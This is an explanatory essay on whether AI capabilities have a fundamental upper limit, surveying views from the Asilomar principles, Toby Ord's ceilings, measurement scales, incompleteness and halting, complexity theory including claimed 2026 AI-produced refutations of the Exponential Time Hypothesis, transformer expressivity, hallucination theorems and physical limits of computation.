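# Whether AI capabilities have a fundamental limit, and what new problems more capable AI might uncover

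## The question of an upper limit, and what would count as one

The upper limit of artificial intelligence (AI), if there is one, is the highest level of capability that a machine could reach. Capability means what a system can do on a specified kind of task with specified resources. Logicians, physicists, economists and computer scientists have all proposed limits, a few before electronic computers existed, and they disagree about how high the limits are and which one AI would reach first. A system that surpasses human experts can uncover previously unknown problems that need a quick response. The number of such problems to expect depends partly on how far capability can rise.

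The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on what AI will be able to do, because there is no consensus about them. This advice is number 19 of the 23 principles and is titled "Capability Caution". The institute, a think tank concerned with risks from powerful technologies, drew up the list around a conference at Asilomar in California. Its staff compiled existing views, surveyed the attendees, had small groups revise the wording and then polled everyone again. At least 90% of participants supported each principle on the final list, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). A large group of AI researchers signed the principles, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute reported that the California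 Legislature later endorsed them.

Capability Caution is the first item under the heading "Longer-term Issues". Later items under that heading include demands that AI systems that improve themselves be strictly controlled and that superintelligence serve all of humanity. Someone sure that AI capabilities have a low upper limit would have little reason to include either demand.

*How Smart Can AI Get?* (Ariel Conn, February 2017) collects researchers' different reasons for backing the principle. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville argued that safety researchers should plan for the worst case, as is the default in cryptography and complexity theory, and assume that AI will become maximally capable. If they turn out to be wrong, the assumption will have done no harm. Stefano Ermon of Stanford argued that people a hundred years ago would have found it very hard to imagine the present,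 so we should be cautious about the next hundred years. Two IBM researchers were thinking of AI's benefits. Guruduth Banavar did not want artificial limits on how advanced AI could become, and Francesca Rossi made the fairly strong assumption that there is no upper limit to what people and AI systems could do together.

Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the principle because, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions of any kind. But he disliked it because he thought it suggested that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and that this drew attention away from nearer problems, such as job loss or a terrorist programming an AI system to kill.

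These reasons do not all support the same conclusion. Ermon's supports the principle as worded, which rules out confidence that there is no ceiling as well as confidence that the ceiling is low. Yampolskiy's supports a rule for planning, which a person could follow even while expecting AI to stall, much as an engineer designs a bridge for a load that may never cross it. Whether the rule is a good one depends on how much is lost by over-preparing. Yampolskiy treated that loss as close to zero, while Weld's complaint amounts to saying that over-preparing takes attention away from other problems. Weld's own example slightly weakens his complaint, though, because how much damage a terrorist could do with an AI system depends on how capable such systems get.

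### Levels of capability and units of computation

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Both definitions follow *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report. The report's example of a large group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The example limits the experts' technology because otherwise they could build an ASI and give it the problem.

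Other writers set different thresholds. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. A machine could qualify as AI+ but still perform worse than a well-run research field, and so fall short of ASI. A claim that AI will stop "at the human level" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which humans and how many.

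Researchers measure AI computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The totals are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Effective compute is computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method reaches the same result with a third of the FLOP, the same chips supply three times the effective compute.

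Genewein and colleagues estimate that this quantity grows about tenfold a year, which would amount to a factor of ten billion if the trend lasted a decade. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. They stress that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound.

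### Where progress might stop

A ceiling is a level of capability that a system cannot pass, whether in principle, with given resources or with a given method. The most useful list of possible ceilings has six entries and comes from Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which is mainly about the growth equations for AI that helps to build its own successors.

The highest limits are those of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game in which the other side starts with an overwhelming advantage, and might be unable to forecast chaotic systems. The next limits are on intelligence per unit of resource. Even with the best possible algorithms and hardware, a civilisation in this solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars to draw on, and expansion to others is slow. The hardware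 paradigm may stop progress earlier, since the best possible silicon chip could fall far below what physics permits. The algorithmic paradigm may also stop it earlier, since the best possible neural network might use computation much less efficiently than some other kind of program. Missing training data could be another limit. People know a good deal that they cannot put into words, and a very intelligent system could stay bad at a skill because nobody had any data to train it on.

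Ord's sixth entry is a stall that comes before all of these, because of some weakness in the AI that starts the process. One case that fits, from elsewhere in his paper, is an AI agent that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold (the software around a model that organises its work) while the underlying model stays fixed. Ord expects this to bring some improvement, and then very little more.

Some of these ceilings are much harder to lift than others. Engineers can move away from silicon, researchers can drop neural networks, and people can collect the missing data. Lifting the resource ceiling takes more energy and matter, and nothing lifts the limits of intelligence itself. Evidence about one ceiling is therefore weak evidence about another. For example, a slowdown in chip-making is almost no evidence about what a perfect reasoner could do, and a theorem about perfect reasoners is a poor guide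 to the next five years of neural networks. Ord observes that discussions of self-improving AI sometimes tacitly assume that improvement stops only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational.

### A limit exists; is it near?

A short argument shows that AI capabilities have some limit, but not much follows from it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the argument in a conversation with the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, transcribed as *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*. If the amount of computation is fixed at, for example, 10^40 operations, only finitely many programs fit within that budget, so for any given notion of "best", at least one of them is the best. The same argument would work for a budget of a hundred operations or one that used up the galaxy, so it doesn't show how high the limit is.

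Christiano also considered what happens without a budget. Intelligence would still have an upper bound, in the sense that for any goal there is some optimal way to act. But to find the optimal action, a machine would have to do something like simulate every universe it might be in. He guessed this would be doubly exponentially slow, so no physical system could reach that bound.

Chalmers also kept the two claims apart. He accepted that the laws of physics cap both speed and intelligence, but thought human processing unlikely to be anywhere close to the cap. He offered this as how things look "on the face of it" and gave no calculation. Genewein and colleagues go a little further, noting that more computation lets digital systems think faster, hold more in working memory, and copy themselves together with everything they have learned. A brain can do none of that, so they think a plateau at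 or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for large collectives of AI systems. They also set out physical, logical and mathematical limits that bind any ASI, but concede that these do not easily settle whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

Even a ceiling far above present capabilities could be reached within decades if growth is exponential. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would reach a ceiling two orders of magnitude above its present level in two years, and one twenty orders of magnitude above it in twenty. Past growth is not much help in telling how far away a ceiling is, because exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve, as Ord notes. In the simplest such curve, the logistic, a quantity at 1% of its final level grows only 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling, and no existing measure of AI progress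 is precise enough to detect that difference.

### The scale decides what looks like a limit

So far "higher" and "lower" have gone undefined. Chalmers admitted that his argument assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that it can be compared between systems. People who accept this still disagree about what to measure. According to Ord, the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new capabilities. On this view, a model that improves only because it used more data and computation has become more capable but not more intelligent. Even if everyone agreed on a ranking of all AI systems from worst to best, they would still have to decide what numbers to attach to the ranks.

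In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts the result. If one player is rated d points higher, the ratio of that player's expected score to the opponent's, counting a draw as half a win, is 10^(d/400). A 200-point lead gives a ratio of about 3 to 1, and a 400-point lead gives 10 to 1. Elo is derived from a more basic quantity, playing strength, which is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths equals the ratio of their expected scores. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of their strength, multiplied by one constant and added to another.

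Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, traced chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found an average gain of 37.6 Elo points a year. Plotted in Elo, this is a straight line that looks like steady, unexciting progress. Converted to odds of winning, the same gain is growth of about 24% a year, which doubles the odds every 3.2 years and multiplies them roughly 670,000 times over the 62 years.

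The unit also affects how sharply returns appear to diminish as inputs grow. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times more computing power went with 242 more Elo points in chess. They concluded that linear improvement takes exponentially more computation, and contrasted this with the power law that economists usually assume between inputs and outputs. But 242 Elo points is a factor of four in strength, so strength quadruples with each tenfold increase in computing power. This is a power law, with an exponent of about 0.6. For chess, then, the contrast with economics comes from the choice of Elo. They also found that ten times more computing power improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree. That result is harder to attribute to the unit, because a degree is a fixed amount of temperature.

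Switching between a measure and its logarithm cannot create or remove a ceiling. If strength grows without bound, so does its logarithm, and Ord calls two measures "similar" when they rise without bound together. Whether chess programs improve linearly or exponentially is therefore a question only about pace. When two measures are not similar, one can have a ceiling while the other does not, and Ord's example is reliability.

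Suppose a system answers a long series of questions. At 99% accuracy it makes a mistake about once in 100 questions, at 99.9% once in 1,000, and at 99.99% once in 10,000. The average run between mistakes grows tenfold at each step, while accuracy rises by 0.9 of a percentage point and then by 0.09. When the system stops making mistakes on that kind of question, the run between them becomes infinite and accuracy reaches 100%, so the same improvement looks unlimited on one measure and capped on the other.

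The time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress from the evaluation organisation METR, behaves somewhat like the length of a run between failures. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's tasks are mostly routine professional work at a computer, and the longest take a person about 16 hours. Ord argues that even with an endless supply of longer tasks, an infinite time horizon would show only perfect reliability on work of that kind. The system might still lack creativity, be unable to keep learning after training, or need far more examples than a person to learn something. Another system could also be much more capable at the same kind of work, if it solved harder problems with less computation.

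## 1931 to 1971: limits from logic and computational complexity

Logicians proved the first theorems about the highest of Ord's ceilings, the limits of intelligence itself, in the 1930s.

A formal system is a list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem. The modern form of the theorem is that if a consistent formal system includes basic arithmetic, and a program could list its axioms, then there is a statement about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

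Gödel encoded statements and proofs as numbers, so that some statements of arithmetic are also statements about what the system can prove. He then constructed a statement, G, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. Suppose there were a proof of G. The system could confirm by arithmetic that this proof exists, and so it would also prove that G is false, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, and that is exactly the condition for G to be true. (Showing that the system cannot disprove G either took a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for it in 1936, with a different statement.)

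The theorem rules out a single system that settles every question of arithmetic, but it doesn't make any particular statement unprovable in every system. Anyone who trusts the original system can add G to it as an axiom, which gives a one-line proof of G. The enlarged system has its own unprovable statement, which a further axiom would settle, and so on without end.

Alan Turing proved a similar result about programs in 1936. The halting problem is to say, given a program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program isn't enough, because one that is still going after a year might stop a second later. Turing's proof, in the form that textbooks now use, goes like this:

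1. Suppose someone has written a program H that takes the text of any program, plus an input for it, and after a finite time correctly prints "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program, D runs H to find out what that program would do with its own text as input. If H prints "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If H prints "halts", D loops forever. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.
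4. In both cases H was wrong about D, so no program can do what H was supposed to do.

The proof shows that every candidate for H fails on some program. No single program makes every candidate fail, because for any given program and input one of the two answers is right, and a trivial program that always prints that answer gets the case right. The difficulty is knowing which answer to print. A tool that checks whether programs finish can be useful and reliable as long as it sometimes gives no answer. In 2006 researchers at Microsoft used one called Terminator to prove that routines in Windows device drivers always finish.

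Some individual cases are still very hard. A short program can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Knowing whether that program halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. Mathematicians have written a similar program for the Riemann Hypothesis, which runs forever if the AI-assisted proof covered in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is correct.

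An AI system on a digital computer is a program, so both theorems apply to it, however much computation it uses. The theorems set a limit in principle, but a system could settle every mathematical question people ever ask without violating either.

### Whether human minds escape

If these limits applied to machines but not to people, AI would have a limit that human mathematicians do not. The philosopher John Lucas argued for this in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose that some formal system F captures everything a mathematician could prove. F cannot prove its own statement G. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so F does not capture everything she can prove. The same reasoning works for any F, so no machine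 can match her. Penrose concluded that the brain must use a physical process that no computer can simulate.

Most logicians reject the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. For a small and familiar system, she might have good reasons from outside the system to believe it is consistent. But the F in the argument is meant to describe all of her own mathematical reasoning. Nobody has written such a system down, and she has no way to show that it is consistent. Good logicians have been wrong about much smaller systems.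 Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on axioms that he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell sent him a contradiction that followed from them.

Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are more like malfunctions. People drop a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every statement. This describes people fairly, but a program can also withdraw an axiom when it finds a contradiction, so the answer doesn't separate minds from machines. In his 1994 version of the argument, Penrose tried to avoid the problem by assuming that the mathematician knows her own reasoning is sound. Chalmers replied in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine.

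People have Gödel-like sentences too. C. H. Whiteley gave an example in 1962, roughly "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert.

The theorems therefore seem to limit people as well. Mathematical practice shows no sign of a human advantage either. The standard axioms known as ZFC are enough to prove nearly everything mathematicians publish, and nobody has produced a theorem that people know but no machine could prove.

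### Problems that are solvable but expensive

The limits that Gödel and Turing proved apply no matter how much time is available. But even when an algorithm can solve a problem in principle, it may take longer than the age of the universe. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022) recounts how, in the 1960s, computer scientists kept finding problems where the running time of the best algorithms grew exponentially with the size of the input. One was deciding whether a network has a path that visits every point exactly once.

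P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The path problem is in NP because an algorithm can quickly check a proposed path. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

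In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Stephen Cook showed that satisfiability, or SAT, is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for some choice of values. Every problem in NP has a program that checks proposed proofs, and Cook turned the run of that program into a formula. The formula's variables record what each memory cell holds at each step, and its conditions require each step to follow from the one before and the last step to be "accept". Some choice of values then satisfies the formula exactly when some proof passes the check. A fast algorithm for SAT would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

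A problem with this property is NP-hard, and an NP-hard problem that is also in NP is NP-complete. Leonid Levin independently discovered the same phenomenon in the Soviet Union. In 1972, Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems were NP-complete.

If P and NP differ, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a claimed proof that two algebraic counterparts of P and NP differ. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that even a correct proof of that would leave open whether P and NP themselves differ.

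### A worst case and a real case: 24,978 places in Sweden

NP-hardness concerns worst cases, and the travelling-salesman problem shows how far a worst-case bound can be from practice. The problem, which is NP-hard, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 possible tours, because the starting city is fixed, the others can come in any order, and direction doesn't matter. Ten cities have 181,440 tours, and the 24,978 places in one Swedish instance have about 10^98,992.

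According to Eurasia Review, Keld Helsgaun found a tour of those places on 18 March 2003 that was 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was within a hundredth of one percent of the best possible. On 20 May 2004 their lower bound reached 855,597, which proved that his tour was optimal. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor.

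At roughly three billion operations a second, the Swedish computation used about 10^19 operations over 85 years. The best algorithms with a worst-case guarantee take roughly 2^n steps, which is about 10^7,519 for this instance.

The researchers managed this by ruling out almost all tours without looking at them. They first solved an easier problem in which a "tour" may use fractions of a road, as long as the fractions at each city add up to two. The solution can't be longer than the best real tour, so its length is a lower bound. They then added inequalities that every real tour satisfies but the fractional solution violates, and solved the problem again, which raised the bound. When they ran out of useful inequalities, they split the problem into cases, such as one where the tour uses a particular road and one where it doesn't. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues used the same approach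 to solve an instance with 85,900 points from chip design.

This works because real maps have structure that the method can exploit. Instances designed to defeat it need far fewer cities. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong constructed 200-city instances on which Concorde, the leading exact solver, needs several days, over a million times longer than on a standard instance of similar size. So a worst-case bound is a poor guide to how well an AI system can plan deliveries, particularly if a route within 0.01% of the best is good enough. The bound is more relevant when an opponent chooses the problem, as cryptographers do, although the security of their systems rests on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP.

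### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Cook's result doesn't show how much worse than polynomial the hard problems are. If one NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, then they all do, but their exact worst-case complexities "differ widely" (Impagliazzo and Paturi, 2013, *Exact Complexity and Satisfiability*). In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed a precise conjecture about the time needed to solve one problem, 3-SAT. This is SAT restricted to formulas made of clauses that must all hold, where each clause has three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

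A 3-SAT formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments. By the 2020s, better algorithms had reduced the worst case to about 2^(0.39n) steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that the coefficient of n in the exponent cannot be brought arbitrarily close to zero. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) formulates it as the claim that, for some constant c > 0, no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, ignoring factors that are polynomial in the formula's length.

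If ETH is true, more computing power helps little in the worst case. With an exponent of 0.39n, a computer twice as fast handles between two and three more variables in the same time. By Genewein and colleagues' estimate, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in a decade, which would add about 85 variables.

ETH now looks false. Genewein and colleagues, in the late-2026 revision of *From AGI to ASI*, list "candidate refutations" of it among the things that AI systems have produced. They cite two papers, one from OpenAI and one that credits Anthropic's Claude. The companies announced them on the same day, 26 October 2026. Both papers give an algorithm that solves 3-SAT, and even counts the solutions, in time

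2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, which ETH rules out.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with a small puzzle. There are three switches and two rules: switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and switch 2 or switch 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Counting the settings for each rule separately and multiplying would be quick, but it would give the wrong total because both rules involve switch 2. The method therefore replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a mixture, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, where T is an adjustable number. The total then becomes 5 − 2T.

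At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two parts. One part has 3 good settings and the other has 1, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 for the whole puzzle. The algorithm also calculates the line's slope at T = 1, −2, and follows the line back to T = 0 to get the true count, 5. In a large puzzle the line becomes a complicated curve, and the puzzle splits only partially at each value of T. The hard part of the proof is to keep the total number of steps well below the number needed to try every setting.

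### How complexity theorists regard the refutations

By December 2026 many complexity theorists treated ETH as false, but no independent review had certified either company's proof. Lance Fortnow, one of the field's best-known bloggers, had not verified OpenAI's proof when he wrote *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) for Computational Complexity, but he thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". Brunner, Demaine and colleagues take the refutation as given in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026). Others were more cautious. Dias and Lima accept OpenAI's proof without assessing it, and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) refers to preprints that "claim to refute" ETH.

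There are good reasons for the confidence, since a fatal error would have had to escape both proof-checking software and the people who reworked the argument. OpenAI also released a proof in Lean, a language in which software checks every deduction. Fortnow notes that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound, but that bound still refutes ETH. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. At least one more argument followed in late November. Eurasia Review mentions a preprint by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, and John D. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports a "simpler refutation".

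Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted ETH, are organising an independent examination. The Eurasia Review article stresses that taking part does not mean certifying the result. A person also has to confirm that a Lean statement means what it should, for example that it defines "running time" correctly.

### What would and would not follow

If the refutations hold, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about SAT, is also false, because it implies ETH. Some other problems would also have faster worst-case algorithms, including finding the largest group of points in a network with no two directly linked, which translates into 3-SAT without adding many variables.

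Other problems gain nothing from the new algorithms. Computational Complexity gives the travelling-salesman problem as an example, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* finds the same obstacle in problems whose solution must form a connected network. The natural translation turns n points into about n · log n variables, and the extra factor of log n more than cancels the algorithms' savings.

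P = NP would not follow either, because the new running time is still far above polynomial. Fortnow points out that it is not even close to what subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require.

Researchers had also used ETH to argue that hundreds of other problems have no fast algorithms. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need re-examination, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. The effect may be smaller, though, because Brunner and colleagues show that many of these results still hold, in slightly weaker form, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older conjecture from 1990 that is itself unproven. It is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict it,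 since their exponent eventually exceeds n^0.99, n^0.999 and every other n^(1−ε).

For now, neither algorithm would speed up solving any formula that people actually want to solve, because the constants are too large. Dias and Lima calculate that if OpenAI's unspecified constant were 2, the general bound would beat trying every assignment only above about 10^32 variables. If it were 3, the threshold would be about 10^126 variables, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. They also traced the constants through OpenAI's proof for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, where the guarantee beats trying every assignment only when the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, is more than a billion digits long.

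Anthropic's algorithm looks somewhat better but is still impractical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), a preprint written with Anthropic's models, compares it with the best existing algorithms on formulas with as many clauses as variables. The preprint lowers the size at which Anthropic's algorithm would start to outperform them from about 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420, again roughly 10^126.

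These figures come from the proofs' guarantees, so the algorithms could perform better, and later ones could have much smaller constants. Impagliazzo told AFP that the result does not currently threaten security, but that future extensions might require stronger encryption (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard).

ETH shows that a conjectured limit can be false even when many papers rely on it. It also shows that refuting such a limit need not make any practical problem easier. SAT solvers were already handling chip-design formulas with millions of variables before ETH was refuted.

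### Limits of a single architecture

Gödel's and Turing's theorems apply to every program. Other theorems concern only the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them all in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Each pass through the layers produces one new token. The number of sequential steps in a pass stays the same however long the input is.

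William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a class of shallow circuits called TC0 can do anything a transformer does in one pass, assuming the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. These circuits have a fixed depth, and their gates can take a majority vote over many inputs.

Given five cups in a row and a long list of instructions to rearrange them, a person can work out the final order by updating it after each instruction. Most complexity theorists believe that no TC0 circuits can do this for lists of every length, and if they are right, no single transformer can do it in one pass. Like P ≠ NP, that belief is unproven. The limit would not prevent a model with enough layers from handling lists of, say, a hundred instructions.

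Step-by-step reasoning removes much of the restriction. A model that writes out intermediate results reads each new token back in before it produces the next, so a longer answer gives it more consecutive steps. In the cups example, it can write down the order after each instruction. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a slightly generalised transformer can do this kind of tracking with a number of reasoning steps proportional to the input's length. If the number of steps may grow as any polynomial in the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

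These results are about what a network could compute with the right weights. Training may not find those weights, so a model can fail at a task that its architecture allows.

Other theorems concern errors. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli define a hallucination as any output that differs from a computable "ground truth" function. They take a list of all the language models that some procedure could generate and construct a ground truth that disagrees with the first model on one question, with the second on another, and so on, so that every model is wrong somewhere. This is close to Turing's argument and, as a forecast, has the same weakness. It doesn't show how often a model will be wrong on questions that anyone would ask.

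Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) gives a rate of false statements for facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of such facts appear exactly once in the training data, then about 20% of those the model could come across should be ones it has never seen. A model whose probabilities match the data's will make statements about unseen facts at roughly that rate. Because it can only guess at them, the theorem predicts false statements about 20% of the time.

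The prediction applies to a model that has to answer from memory and keeps its probabilities matched to the data. Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors pointed out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a system could avoid such errors by answering only what it can look up or calculate, and otherwise replying "I don't know". Such a system would be less useful, so the constraint is a trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes.

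Tools and search can overcome the limits of a model's architecture. A model that can run code can compute more than a single pass allows, and a model with a reliable register of births doesn't have to guess birthdays. Search helps most when answers are hard to find but easy to check, as with problems in NP. A system can then generate thousands of candidates, most of them wrong, and keep the one that passes the check.

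Models that use tools don't escape the older theorems, because a model together with its tools is just a larger program. A system that tries every possible Lean proof in order of length will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. But if it has found nothing after a year, no general method can determine whether a longer proof exists.

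## 1961 to 2000: limits from physics

Complexity theorists count the steps in a computation but not the physical resources each step uses. Between 1961 and 2000, physicists worked out the minimum time, energy, matter and space that a computer needs. Their results bear on one of Ord's ceilings, the limit on intelligence per unit of resource.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

In the 1950s physicists expected every logical step to use a minimum amount of energy. Heat keeps the parts of any device in random motion with an energy of about kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. A signal with much less energy than that would disappear in the noise. The mathematician John von Neumann guessed that each operation must turn at least kT ln 2 of energy into heat.

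Rolf Landauer of IBM, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), tied the cost to steps that lose information, so that nobody could work out the input from the output. Resetting a bit to 0 is the simplest case. Before the reset the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. But the laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one, so the difference between the old 0 and the old 1 has to survive somewhere, usually in the motion of nearby molecules. This raises the entropy of the surroundings, a logarithmic count of their possible microscopic states, by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that means releasing heat of at least

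kT ln 2.

At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most roughly 3 × 10^20 bits. Flipping a bit has no such minimum, because flipping it again restores the original value.

In 1973 Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, showed that computers can avoid steps that lose information, which Landauer had thought impossible. A program can keep a record of its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run backwards, which returns the record to its blank state without erasing anything. This method, called reversible computing, takes extra memory and roughly twice as many steps, but in principle it can bring the energy used per step arbitrarily close to zero. Landauer accepted in *Information is Physical* (1991) that no step has a minimum energy requirement. In *Zig Zag Path to Understanding* (1994), he looked back on the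 search for ultimate limits and wrote that "all of the first answers have been misleading".

Experiments support the limit on erasure. In 2012 physicists in Lyon, Augsburg and Kaiserslautern measured the heat released by erasing a single bit, and in 2016 another group switched a magnetic bit using only 44% more energy than the minimum. A few philosophers of physics, including John Norton, argue that the usual derivations are circular, but most physicists accept the principle. A real computer would have to release more heat than the minimum anyway, because the formula describes an infinitely slow erasure. Karel Proesmans and colleagues showed in 2020 that the extra heat grows in proportion to the speed of erasure.

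### Speed, memory and distance

Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a limit on speed in 1962. A mass m contains energy mc², where c is the speed of light, and quantum mechanics associates an energy E with a frequency E/h, where h is Planck's constant. Bremermann concluded that no computer can process more than

c²/h ≈ 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram.

A computer with the mass of the Earth would perform about 10^75 operations a second. If it could test one encryption key per operation, it would try every 256-bit key in about two minutes, but trying every 512-bit key would take nearly 10^72 years.

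Critics objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time, as Seth Lloyd of MIT recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). In the 1990s, Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin supplied a sounder basis by proving that a system with average energy E needs at least h/(4E) to change into a state that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first. If each operation requires one such change, the maximum rate is 4E/h, four times Bremermann's figure. The limit depends on this assumption, and in 2017 Stephen Jordan described quantum systems that carry out long computations faster than this rate. He argued that energy limits speed only under further assumptions about how densely matter can store information and how fast signals travel.

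Physics supplies limits on both. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is h divided by 2π. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, this comes to about 10^42 bits, while a one-terabyte drive holds about 10^13. Bekenstein's argument used black holes, whose entropy depends on their surface area. Dropping an object into a black hole enlarges the hole by an amount that depends on the object's energy. If the object had held more entropy than the hole gained, total entropy would have fallen, contrary to the second law of thermodynamics. Horacio Casini proved a version of the bound from quantum field theory in 2008.

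No signal travels faster than the speed of light, c, so a message takes at least d/c seconds to cover a distance d. That is a third of a nanosecond for ten centimetres, about one cycle of a modern processor, and 0.04 seconds for the diameter of the Earth. A bigger computer can do more work in total, but signals take longer to cross it. The delay hardly affects a job that splits into independent pieces, but it is a serious constraint when each step needs the result of the last and the data are far apart.

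### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied these limits to an imaginary computer that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, it would have 9 × 10^16 joules and could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing that energy among more processors would not raise the total, because each would run proportionally slower.

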